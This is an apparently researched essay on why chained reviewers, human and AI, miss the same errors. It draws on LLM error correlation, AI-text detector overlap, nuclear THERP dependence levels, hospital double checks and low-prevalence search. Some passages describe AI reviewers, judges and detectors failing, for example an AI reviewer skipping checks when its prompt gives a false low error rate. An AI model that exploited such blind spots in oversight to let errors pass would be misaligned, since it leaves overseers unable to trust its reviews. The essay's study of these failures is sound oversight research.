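Language models have made it cheap to add reviewers, and also to write many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out. But different models often make the same mistakes, so using models from different companies may not provide reviewers with different weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public collections. In a collection covering 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. In a larger collection, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

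Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. More accurate models may therefore be less varied than their different names suggest. Part of the agreement could come from the questions, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but the models would still share that difficulty.

The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong and doesn't measure how often that happens, so it is not a conditional miss rate. It is most relevant to systems such as Yi's, which accept an answer when two models agree on it. It also matters when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

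Joint misses are easier to see in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which compares programs that detect AI-written text. A miss is an AI-written text that the detector labels as human writing. On one set of test texts, a freely available detector missed 28% of the AI-written ones. Pangram 4, a commercial detector from the same developer, missed 36% of the texts that the free detector had missed but only 4% of those it had caught. These rates imply that Pangram 4 missed about 13% of the AI-written texts overall. The multiplication rule predicts that under 4% would get past both detectors, but about 10% did.

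The detector Binoculars works on a different principle, and its misses had a correlation of 0.27 with the free detector's, compared with 0.43 for the two related detectors. But Binoculars missed 27% of AI-written texts overall, and the correlation formula from the previous section implies that it and the free detector would both miss about 13%. The related detector was therefore the better one to add to the free detector for catching AI text, because its greater accuracy outweighed its greater overlap. The best second reviewer is the one with the lowest miss rate on items the first reviewer missed, even if another reviewer differs more from the first.

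The detectors' false alarms, unlike their misses, overlapped no more than chance would predict. On 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, which the researchers treated as human-written, the free detector and Binoculars both flagged 5,278 pages, compared with 5,422 expected if their false alarms were independent. Two reviewers can therefore miss many of the same errors even when their false alarms are unrelated. In that case, acting on a flag from either reviewer would add as many false alarms as it would with fully independent reviewers, but prevent fewer misses.

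Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, ran a test closer to document and code review. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. Reviewing the work in a new session, the same model found 56 of the 150 errors. GPT-5.4, from another company, found 64. Both models found 35 of the same errors, so 65 escaped both, compared with the 54 expected if their misses were independent.

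One review each by Claude and GPT-5.4 found 85 errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer in this comparison, so the gain may not come from using different models. On the 29 pieces for which Song had complete results, one review by each model found 82 of 145 errors and two by GPT-5.4 found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. A weaker model from a third company did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

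The counts also depend on a program that automatically compared each reviewer's findings with descriptions in Korean. Most of Claude's reviews in that round were in English, so the program may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. That would make Claude look weaker, and the combination more valuable, than they were.

Reviewers cannot find some errors without information that the work itself does not contain. Zietsman (2026) argues that AI reviewers therefore need an external specification as well as diversity. Without a statement of what the code should do, a reviewer can compare the code only with itself and with what the model learned in training. To test this, Zietsman planted a bug in each of five functions that made it break an industry convention, then had four AI tools review every function five times. Two of the tools used Anthropic models, and the other two used models from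 OpenAI and Google.

All four tools caught an error in electricity billing every time. Only Google's Gemini caught a function that swapped the fuel reserve times for jet and piston aircraft, which it did in all five attempts. Claude stated the swapped values as the official rule and approved the code. Using a different model was enough to expose that bug, but no tool ever noticed a violation of the medical coding rule that codes for external causes of injury cannot be the main diagnosis. For these reviewers, the coding violation was like the 25 uncatchable errors in the earlier example, and further reviews by the same tools would probably not have helped.

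Tests written from the correct conventions caught all five bugs, but they targeted the planted bugs exactly, which gave them an unfair advantage over the AI reviewers. The result shows that a specification can make an otherwise invisible error detectable, but not how often the specifications people write in practice would. Difficulty also depended on small cues in the code. One tool succeeded on a natural gas trading function in all five attempts, but in only two of five after Zietsman removed an unused line that hinted at the answer.

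### Overlap between human and AI misses

Studies of scientific peer review suggest that a person and an AI model may overlap less in what they criticize than two models do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper at a rate of 20.9%, compared with 5.1% for a person and an AI reviewer and 3.4% for pairs of people. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) also found heavy overlap among models. All the models flagged the same 9.43 paragraphs per paper on average, while Claude Opus 4.7 added only 0.73 that no other model flagged. People raised relatively more of the abstract concerns, and AI reviewers raised more about experiments and formal mathematics.

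These studies count shared criticisms, though, while the catch rate of a chain of reviewers depends on how often they miss the same faults. Nobody has a full list of the faults in a scientific paper, so the studies can't count all the shared misses. Reviewers who make few of the same criticisms can still miss many of the same faults. If two people each pick a few points from a long list of valid ones, they will rarely pick the same ones, but both will miss most of the list.

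*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI models checking AI-written clinical notes were especially likely to miss omissions. It cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions, about the same share as for other errors. If both patterns held for the same material, a doctor would be most useful for catching the omissions that an AI checker overlooks, but would still miss most of them. The two studies used different tasks, so the combination is untested.

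A few studies record which reviewers were wrong on the same cases. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), a pair of trained AI models and the majority of 48 experts each judged 89 research pitches in management. The models were wrong on 33 and the experts on 52. Both were wrong on 20, and about 19 would be expected if their errors were independent, so the experts' mistakes barely helped predict the models' mistakes. But these were judgements of quality on which both sides were often wrong, and 89 cases are too few to rule out moderate dependence.

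Medical evidence is mixed on whether doctors and AI models make the same errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Zöller and colleagues on 2,133 written cases, in which doctors' errors differed more from AI models' errors than the models' errors differed from each other. It also cites a 2024 breast screening study which found that lesions radiologists struggle to diagnose are difficult for AI as well. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published a count of how often its own clinicians and an AI model are wrong on the same cases.

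Amoei and colleagues propose that, before adopting a model, hospitals count how often it and their clinicians misdiagnose the same cases. Clinicians would record a diagnosis before seeing the model's answer, the model would receive the same information, and assessors would compare both with a reference diagnosis. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8%, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, about half the rate in the example.

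The suggested limit is 1.2 times the independent figure, and this model would exceed it. But the model would still be right in 84% of the cases that the clinician got wrong (8 out of 9.5), and a hospital might reasonably want that help. A hospital needs the ratio to judge whether the multiplication rule is safe to use, and the conditional miss rate to judge how much the model could add.

Meeting the limit also requires far more data than most hospitals could collect. Amoei and colleagues would approve a model only if the whole margin of error around its overlap were below the limit. At the error rates in their example, a clinician and a model whose errors were independent would pass 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

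## Reviewers who influence one another

Reviewers who never communicate can still miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. In a chain, reviewers can also influence each other. Suppose Reviewer A approves a draft report and sends it to Reviewer B with a note that the figures are correct. B may misread a figure because of the note, notice something odd but trust A, or skim the draft because A has already read it. In each case B becomes more likely to miss an error that A missed, but each cause needs a different remedy.

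Priming changes what a reviewer perceives. Someone who has heard that a total is 38 may read a badly written 33 as 38, and so have no doubt to raise. The obvious remedy is to hide the first reviewer's answer until the second has recorded one.

Deference means that B notices a possible error but gives way to the earlier verdict. Suppose an AI checker has passed 920 drafts, 20 of which contain errors. Without the AI's verdict, B would flag 80% of the errors and 5% of the sound drafts, missing 4 errors and stopping 45 sound drafts. If B withdraws one objection in four because the AI found nothing wrong, B misses 8 errors and stops about 34 sound drafts. B now makes fewer wrong decisions in total (42 instead of 49), so an organisation that judged B by overall accuracy would reward the change, even though B lets through twice as many errors.

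Sharing responsibility can reduce the effort of both A and B, since A may rely on B to find whatever is left. Two reviewers who each catch 80% of errors when working alone would together let 4% escape if their misses were unrelated. If each reads less closely because of the other and catches only 60%, 16% escape. If each catches 50%, 25% escape, which is more than the 20% one reviewer working alone would miss. Adding the second reviewer therefore does harm once both catch rates fall below about 55%, because 0.45 × 0.45 is roughly 0.2. Hiding A's answer from B would not prevent this, because knowing that A exists is enough to reduce B's effort.

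### The five levels in THERP

Nuclear safety analysts put numbers on this kind of influence decades ago. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP, estimates how often people in nuclear plants will make mistakes, including mistakes in checking each other's work. Its handbook, which appeared in final form in 1983, reduces dependence to five levels. Each level has a formula for the chance that one task fails after the task before it has failed. Applied to review, the formulas turn B's ordinary miss rate, k, into B's conditional miss rate after a miss by A:

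| Level of dependence | B's conditional miss rate | If k is 20% | Both miss, if A also misses 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 20% | 4% |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 24% | 4.8% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 31.4% | 6.3% |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 60% | 12% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 20% |

All five formulas have the same form, as Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out:

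conditional miss rate = a + (1 − a) × k

The degree of dependence, *a*, is 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. In effect, B automatically repeats that share of A's misses and judges the rest at the usual miss rate.

When both reviewers have the same miss rate, *a* equals the correlation between their misses, so we can compare THERP's levels with measured results. The joint misses of the two AI models in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* correspond to a degree of dependence of about 43%, not far below THERP's high level. We therefore can't tell from a high value whether reviewers influenced each other or simply found the same items hard.

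Even low dependence matters when reviewers are good. If two reviewers each miss 5% of errors and work independently, both will miss the same error 1 time in 400. Low dependence nearly doubles that rate, to about 1 in 205, and high dependence raises it to about 1 in 38.

Analysts have to choose a level of dependence for each pair of tasks. The draft of Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980) advises a higher level for tasks that are close together in time or place, and for people with similar training, status and responsibilities. If two levels seem equally suitable, the analyst should take the higher one.

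The draft also gives the example of a man checking his own tax return. If he repeats his sums in the same way, dependence is high. If he adds the columns in the opposite direction, it is low but not zero, because he can still misread a 3 as an 8 both times. If he waits a day, he will have forgotten the sums, and the two rounds of arithmetic are effectively independent. But he will probably interpret an ambiguous instruction on the form as he did the day before, so dependence remains high or complete for that kind of error, and the second check is almost worthless for catching it.

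For people who check routine work in a nuclear plant, Swain and Guttmann estimate these miss rates:

| Type of check | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Routine check without written materials | 20% |
| Routine check with a checklist or written procedure | 10% |
| Special one-off check, such as a supervisor checking a novice | 5% |
| Check in which the checker takes a measurement | 1% |

They had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from their own experience in weapons production and from studies of factory inspectors, who found between 30% and 90% of defects. They attribute the differences mostly to trust. A checker who believes an operator is reliable expects the work to be correct and often fails to see an error in plain view. When the operator is a novice, the checker expects mistakes and takes more care.

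When several people check the same routine task, Swain and Guttmann assume high dependence between the checkers and give no credit for any checker after the second. If three checkers each miss 20% of errors, the multiplication rule predicts that 0.8% of errors will escape. Under their assumptions, 12% escape, the same as with two checkers.

They expect supervisors to catch even fewer errors. An operator who receives a single spoken instruction to reopen a valve forgets it about once in 1,000 times. When that happens, they estimate, the supervisor has a 90% chance of believing that the valve is open, because supervisors seldom check for such a rare error. The supervisor therefore lowers the rate of undetected failures only from 1 in 1,000 to 0.9 in 1,000, and the handbook advises analysts to ignore the difference.

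THERP's formulas don't account for A becoming less careful because B is there. They raise B's miss rate but hold A's fixed, so even complete dependence lets no more errors escape than A would alone. To include this effect, an analyst has to raise A's miss rate separately.

### Where the levels came from

Swain and Guttmann chose the levels by judgement. They considered a logarithmic scale, but for two tasks that each fail 0.3% of the time, it gave a joint failure chance of about 1 in 25,000 under low dependence, which they thought unrealistically small. They also tried placing the three middle levels about a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way from independence to complete dependence, but that made the step from zero to low dependence too large. They found the results from the final values believable, but called the values interim and hoped that others would verify their "speculations".

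More than forty years later, according to Yang and Park, analysts still use the original values, which have no documented technical basis. Yang and Park tried to estimate the degree of dependence from an experiment in which students operated a simulated nuclear plant and raised its power from 2% to 50%. Let q be the share of students who failed a later action among those who had failed an earlier one. Rearranging the general formula gives

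a = (q − k)/(1 − k)

For one pair of actions, five of 15 students failed the earlier action, and one of those five also failed the later one. So q is 20%, and the estimated degree of dependence is 19.9%. One more joint failure would have doubled the estimate, and one fewer would have reduced it to zero. For another pair, the only student who failed the earlier action also failed the later one, which gives an estimate of 100%. The eight pairs in the worked table have estimates from 20% to 100%, each based on one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials.

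The estimates also depend on the choice of k. Yang and Park used 0.1%, a standard value from another method, because the failure rates in the experiment already included any influence from earlier actions. For one pair of actions, q was 53%, and they estimated the degree of dependence at 53%. About a third of all the students failed the later action in that pair, and setting k to a third would lower the estimate to 30%.

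Yang and Park describe the analysis as preliminary. It shows how to estimate dependence from failure counts, but the counts are far too small to replace THERP's values. The same student also performed both actions in each pair, so even a larger experiment of this kind would not show how much a checker depends on the person who did the work.

Later work in nuclear safety has put more emphasis on why one failure leads to another. SPAR-H is a simpler method that borrows THERP's levels. In *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, Whaley and Kelly (2012) trace dependence to a mistaken understanding that persists from one task to the next. An operator who has misunderstood the situation will probably keep acting wrongly until new information corrects the misunderstanding, whereas one who understands it but presses the wrong button is no more likely to make another error afterwards.

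Whaley and Kelly give the example of a plant that is losing cooling water while shut down. The operators may disbelieve the instrument that shows the level falling. But if it falls far enough, the pumps begin to malfunction and alarms sound. Whaley and Kelly judge that this would force the operators to reassess, and therefore treat the next action as independent of the earlier failure, even though the same people perform it. A different crew does not guarantee independence, because people in the same organisation may share beliefs. Whaley and Kelly expect dependence when a checker stands at the operator's shoulder, knows and trusts the operator, and has no form to complete.

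The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, has since developed a model with a similar emphasis. It starts from how the failure of one action changes the circumstances in which people perform later ones, rather than from a fixed set of levels.

These arguments suggest that a second reviewer is most useful when they have information that the first reviewer lacked or did not use. In document review, for example, the second reviewer might read the original contract if the first read only a summary. If both read only the summary, its mistakes will affect both reviews, even if the reviewers form their opinions separately.

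### Double checks in a children's hospital

Hospitals provide better evidence about one person checking another. The most detailed evidence comes from a study at a children's hospital in Sydney, one of those covered by *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*. In 2016, trained observers on nine wards watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine to 1,523 children. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check most medicines independently, and neither nurse was supposed to tell the other any details before or during the check.

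The observers recorded what each nurse gave and how the check took place. They classed a check as primed if the nurses shared information at even one step. A reviewer who did not know which doses had received a double check then compared the observations with the patients' charts to find errors. Errors included departures from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, but not doses given at the wrong time.

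| | Double check required | Double check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Independent double checks | 36 | 7 |
| All complete double checks | 3,332 | 416 |
| Errors per 100 doses with a double check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses without one | 71 | 37 |
| Odds ratio for an error | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

Of the doses for which policy required a double check, 1.0% received an independent one, 92.5% a primed one, and 6.5% an incomplete one or none. An odds ratio compares the odds of an error with and without a double check, so a value of 1 means no difference. The researchers adjusted it for characteristics of the nurses, patients and circumstances, and the range in brackets is its margin of error. The range for required checks includes 1, so the study found no clear benefit. It also found no clear benefit for the potential severity of errors.

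The result is still compatible with a small benefit. If 71 of every 100 doses contain an error without a double check, an odds ratio of 0.65, the most favourable end of the range, would lower that to about 61. The second nurse would then have prevented about one error in seven. A checker who caught 70% of all errors would have reduced the figure to about 21. But this comparison does not directly measure the second nurse's catch rate, because the nurse may have had no chance to see some of the errors, such as those made after the check.

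Optional double checks had a better result even though almost all of them were primed too, so priming alone can't explain why the required checks did so little. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for an optional check, so some may have asked because they were unsure. A colleague who hears a real doubt has a reason to look closely, much like Swain and Guttmann's supervisor with a novice. Dose errors were also less common with an optional check, at 17.3 per 100 doses compared with 29.0.

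But the nurses chose which doses to have checked, and those doses may have been safer for reasons the observers did not record. The medicines with optional checks were also less risky in general. So the result does not show that making required checks optional would prevent errors.

There were only 43 independent double checks among the 5,140 doses, too few to test separately, so the researchers combined them with the primed ones. They also could not tell whether sharing more information made a check worse. They estimated that each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, which adds up to about 133 hours of nursing time a day across the hospital.

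An earlier randomized simulation had a more encouraging result. The experimenters assigned 43 pairs of intensive care and emergency nurses to double-checking or single-checking and planted errors in the scenario. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs (33%) detected the errors, compared with two of the 22 single-checking pairs (9%). The sample was small, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time.

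If two nurses who each had a 9% chance of detecting the errors had worked independently, at least one nurse would have detected them in about 17% of pairs. About a third of the double-checking pairs detected them, so there is no sign that working together made nurses worse on average. Talking to a colleague can also help someone act on a suspicion. In some pairs it had the opposite effect, because one nurse voiced a concern and the other gave false reassurance or hurried them along.

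*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* concludes that research has not established whether double-checking reduces medication errors. One difficulty is that many studies count a double check as done if it was recorded, regardless of how the nurses carried it out. The review also reports that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. In that situation, hiding the senior nurse's answer from the junior nurse would help only if the junior nurse could also disagree without confronting the senior one.

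### Checking after a machine

Dietlind Cymek, Linda Onnasch and a colleague at the Technical University of Berlin tested whether people also make less effort when the other checker is a machine, according to TechSpot's *Working with robots and AI could lead to human complacency*. They had 42 people look for defects in images of circuit boards for 90 minutes. The images were blurred, and participants had to move a sharpening tool over a board to see each part of it, so the researchers could measure how much of each board a person had looked at, as well as how many defects they found.

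Some participants worked alone. Others believed they were in a team with a robot called Panda, which had already inspected the boards and left red marks near possible defects. According to the British Psychological Society, the researchers asked the team members to "double check" their work and those working alone to carry out "quality control".

The team members searched the boards about as thoroughly as the others but found fewer defects. IFLScience's *Humans Turn To Social Loafing When Robots Help With Tasks* reports that the difference appeared towards the end, after participants had seen Panda flag several defects correctly. The researchers think people kept looking but paid less attention to what they saw, because they assumed the robot had already dealt with it. Psychologists call this loss of effort in a group "social loafing".

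The timing fits reduced effort, since participants needed experience of the robot before they could rely on it. But the red marks drew attention to parts of each board, and might have led people to treat the unmarked parts as sound. The experiment can't distinguish this kind of priming or deference from reduced effort. The different instructions may have mattered too.

Cymek considers the laboratory setting the main limitation. SciTechDaily's *Will Robots Cause Workers To Become Lazier* notes that participants knew the researchers were watching, which makes loafing less likely. They also saw only the results of Panda's work and never worked alongside it. Skilled inspectors who use such a robot every day might rely on it more or learn which defects it tends to miss.

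For anyone who manages reviewers, the most important result may be that the amount of searching did not change. A company that tracked how long reviewers kept each document open, or whether they scrolled to the end, would have found nothing wrong with the team members. Planting errors that the AI checker misses would reveal more. If the AI flags every planted error, a person can score perfectly by following its marks.

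A reviewer who agrees with an AI system's mistake may have deferred to the system or may have made the same mistake independently. The people who accepted misspelled surnames in Yi's test, for instance, might have read the unclear print the same way without help. Telling the difference requires comparing people who see the AI's verdict with people who judge the same items without it.

### Two people and a biometric match

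Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires a double check for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people, typically from a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The requirement does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as those that unlock a phone.

An organisation that uses remote identification may not act on a match unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons". Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border authorities are likely to be important users of these systems, so this exception could remove much of the protection. The requirement was due to apply from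 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed it to 2 December 2027.

Either person can stop a false match by refusing to confirm it, so THERP's figures apply directly. If each person would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches, both would confirm between 4% and 20% of them, depending on how strongly their mistakes correlate.

How much the second person adds therefore depends on what "separately" means, and the Act does not define the word. An accompanying recital, which explains the law's purpose, says that one of the two people may be the system's operator, and that it could be enough for the system's logs to record the separate verifications automatically.

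A log with two names and two times would satisfy a weak reading of "independent", but two people can produce that log without checking independently. In the Sydney study, nurses completed a double check for more than nine in ten of the doses that required one, under a written policy that explained independence in detail, yet almost all of those checks were primed. Similarly, if an operator tells a colleague "the system has found him, can you confirm?", the log will look the same as if the colleague had decided alone.

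A more useful reading would require each person to compare the images and record a decision before learning the other's. The software could enforce this by hiding the operator's answer. It would also help if the second person did not report to the first, given the nursing research on junior staff.

Even then, both people would know that the system had proposed a match. Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output. Awareness may not be enough, since the participants in Berlin apparently searched as carefully as before but noticed less. An agency could reduce the system's influence by showing each person several similar faces without indicating which one it had chosen. But the faces in a false match will often be hard to tell apart, so two people working in isolation may still make the same mistake.

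The argument for this stricter reading is based mainly on reasoning about how reviewers influence each other. The Sydney researchers saw too few independent checks to measure their benefit, and the Berlin experiment had no second human reviewer. An agency that adopts the stricter procedure could test it by adding known false matches to the review and counting how often both people confirm them.

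## Reviewers who check less when fewer errors are expected

The multiplication rule treats a reviewer's catch rate as the same in every review chain. Suppose a reviewer catches about 90% of errors when 10 in 100 drafts contain one. An organisation then adds an AI checker before the reviewer, and only 2 in 100 of the drafts that reach the reviewer contain an error. Under the rule, the reviewer still catches about 90%. But a reviewer who finds at most one error in every fifty drafts may well start reading faster, and might do the same if the drafts had simply improved and nobody else were checking them.

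### How long it pays to keep looking

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how much checking is worthwhile as errors become rarer. The model comes from search theory, which B. O. Koopman set out for the US Navy in the 1940s. A draft contains an error with probability q, and a reviewer looks for it for V minutes. If there is an error, then

chance of finding it = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there. In Lijo's worked example κ is 5 minutes, so five minutes of checking find 63% of errors and ten minutes find 86%. An error takes 10 minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it, but costs 600 minutes if it escapes, so finding one saves 590 minutes.

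Each extra minute of checking costs one minute. What it saves depends on the chance that the draft contains an error the reviewer has not found yet, which is q × e^(−V/κ). The reviewer finds such an error at a rate of 1/κ per minute, so another minute saves about

590 × q × e^(−V/κ) ÷ 5

minutes. At first this is usually much more than one, but it falls as the search goes on. The reviewer should stop when it reaches one, which happens when

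q × e^(−V/κ) = 5/590 = 0.85%

The left-hand side is also the escape rate, the chance that an error is present and still unfound when the reviewer stops. The right-hand side doesn't contain q, so a reviewer who knows the error rate and stops at the best moment releases 0.85% of drafts with an error, whether 10% or 2% had one before review. Only the checking time, V = κ × ln(q/0.85%), changes with q.

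| Drafts arriving with an error | Minutes of checking | Catch rate | Drafts released with an error | Released if the catch rate stayed at 91.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 | 91.5% | 0.85% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 | 83% | 0.85% | 0.42% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 0.85% | 0.17% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 0.85% | 0.08% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.5% | 0.04% |

In this model, an AI checker that cuts the error rate from 10% to 2% therefore saves about 134 hours of checking per 1,000 drafts, but as many errors escape as before. Under the multiplication rule, a fifth as many would escape. Once the error rate falls below 0.85%, errors are too rare to be worth looking for, so the reviewer stops checking and every error the AI checker missed gets through.

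Making errors quicker to find does improve quality. If links to the sources cut the average search time to 2.5 minutes, the escape rate halves. The time lost to an escaped error also matters, and it is often someone other than the reviewer who loses it. A reviewer who considered only 100 of the 600 minutes lost would stop checking at an escape rate of 5.6%.

The escape rate is exactly constant only under Lijo's assumptions, which include at most one error per draft, perfect repairs and no false alarms. The reviewer must also finish the planned checking time even after finding an error. If the reviewer stops at the first error instead, the escape rate rises slightly as drafts get cleaner, from 0.60% of all drafts when 30% arrive with an error to 0.77% when 10% do and 0.84% when 2% do.

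Another assumption is that all errors take equally long to find on average. If some take longer, an AI checker that mostly removes the easy ones could make the outcome considerably worse. Suppose 8 of every 100 drafts contain an error that takes 3.75 minutes to find on average, and another 2 contain one that takes 10 minutes, so the overall average is still 5. With Lijo's costs, the best checking time is 11.3 minutes, and about 1.0% of drafts go out with an error. If an AI checker then removes all the easy errors and none of the hard ones, the best checking time drops to 1.7 minutes, and 1.7% of drafts go out with an error. Escapes rise by about 60% even though the AI checker removed 80% of the errors, because the long search for easy errors also used to turn up hard ones. The reviewer is still acting sensibly, because the time saved outweighs the cost of the extra escapes.

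### Believing that errors are rarer than they are

A reviewer can only choose the best checking time if they know the error rate. If they believe that 1% of drafts contain an error when 10% do, they will check for less than a minute instead of 12.3, and 8.5% of drafts will go out with an error instead of 0.85%. A time sheet would show about 12 minutes saved per draft, but after counting the losses from the extra missed errors, the organisation would be 33.5 minutes per draft worse off. Overestimating the error rate tenfold would leave it only about 7 minutes worse off, so it is safer to trust the AI checker too little than too much.

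It also takes a lot of evidence to justify not checking at all. According to Lijo, someone would have to examine 352 drafts thoroughly and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%.

Lijo tested how a false error rate affects an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked short briefs that gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies. Lijo planted a wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and a full check took nine lookups. In its instructions, a lookup counted as 3 minutes and an escaped error as 10 hours, so a full check was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

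In the main comparison, the reviewer judged the same 40 draft briefs under different instructions, and 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. The reviewer caught every error when it was told the true rate. When it was told the rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs still contained a wrong figure after review. The reviewer corrected every wrong figure that its lookups exposed, so all the missed errors came from looking up less.

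Warning reviewers to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. Even with the warning, 17.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

The reviewer was following its instructions, though. If 3% had been the true rate, checking nothing would have cost less than checking everything. So the experiment shows how much harm a wrong number in a prompt can do, but not that an AI reviewer checks less on its own when errors are rare. In a separate test, the reviewer received no information about the drafter and checked every line of 20 error-free briefs. Each review was a new session, so the reviewer could not learn from experience that errors were rare.

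The experiment also doesn't test the constant escape rate. The reviewer found every planted error when it made a full check, and only one draft contained an error among the reviews with truthful rates of 2% and 5%. The formula recommends reducing checking gradually, but the reviewer made either nine lookups or none in 96% of the reviews with truthful rates. One person ran the study on one reviewer model and one kind of task, with no human participants.

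### People searching for rare targets

People usually learn how common errors are by doing the work. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) notes that expectations formed this way affect a search differently from expectations set by instructions. Results for an AI reviewer that read an error rate in its prompt may therefore not apply to a person who has found no errors all morning.

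There is much more evidence on people, but most of it comes from tasks in which they search images. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied how often a target appeared in an artificial baggage-screening task. When targets appeared in 1% of images instead of 50%, people missed 30% of them, up from 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

By these figures, people viewing 1,000 images would miss 35 of 500 targets at the higher frequency and 3 of 10 at the lower one. A fixed catch rate would give only 0.7 misses at the lower frequency, so the multiplication rule underestimates misses there by a factor of about four. The escape rate was not constant either, since escapes fell by more than 90%. If reviewers respond this way, an upstream check would still improve quality, but by less than the rule predicts. The participants did not face Lijo's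 costs, and the rare targets were not ones that another checker had already missed, so real review could be better or worse.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to say there was no target, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not consistently change. They also typically raised fewer false alarms. Results did not differ reliably between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport security officers.

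People can miss a rare target because they give up sooner or because they demand more evidence before they report one. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which people looked at fewer objects when targets were rare. Lijo's model allows for giving up sooner, but it assumes that the reviewer recognises every error they see, whereas a person who expects sound work may see a wrong figure and explain it away. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, point to lapses of attention instead. If they are right, a minimum reading time would help little.

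The effect does not always appear. Caruso and colleagues found that it was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. They also describe studies of road hazards and of cancerous blood cells in which the effect appeared only with such feedback. Each confirmed "no target" answer may strengthen the expectation that the next image will have no target. Reviewers of documents seldom get immediate feedback, so the laboratory results may exaggerate the effect on them. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, possibly because researchers published the striking results and left others out.

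Expecting few errors can affect a whole group of reviewers. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If most people miss a target, adding voters makes a majority for the right answer less likely. A rule that stopped an item whenever any one reviewer flagged it would not have this problem.

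No one in these experiments was asked to check AI output. The closest human evidence that Lijo discusses is an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a business problem chosen because the AI model GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes on average. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it were right 60.0% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. The consultants with GPT-4 may have trusted it too much, or checked little because a wrong answer in an experiment had few consequences for them. Lijo suggests that varying the stakes, or telling participants how often the model is wrong, could separate these explanations.

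### Attempts to keep reviewers alert

Researchers have tried many ways to help people find more of the targets that appear rarely, and most have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting short periods with many targets and immediate feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

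Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list further remedies that failed. Showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at did not make their searches more thorough. Recording them on video improved detection overall, but rare targets were still harder to find than common ones.

Becker and colleagues had more success with planted targets. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls, and 10% of the displays contained one. When the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T, and gave feedback on those, the students found more of the rare targets in the other displays. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. Airports already have a system that could work this way. It projects images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, mainly for training and monitoring.

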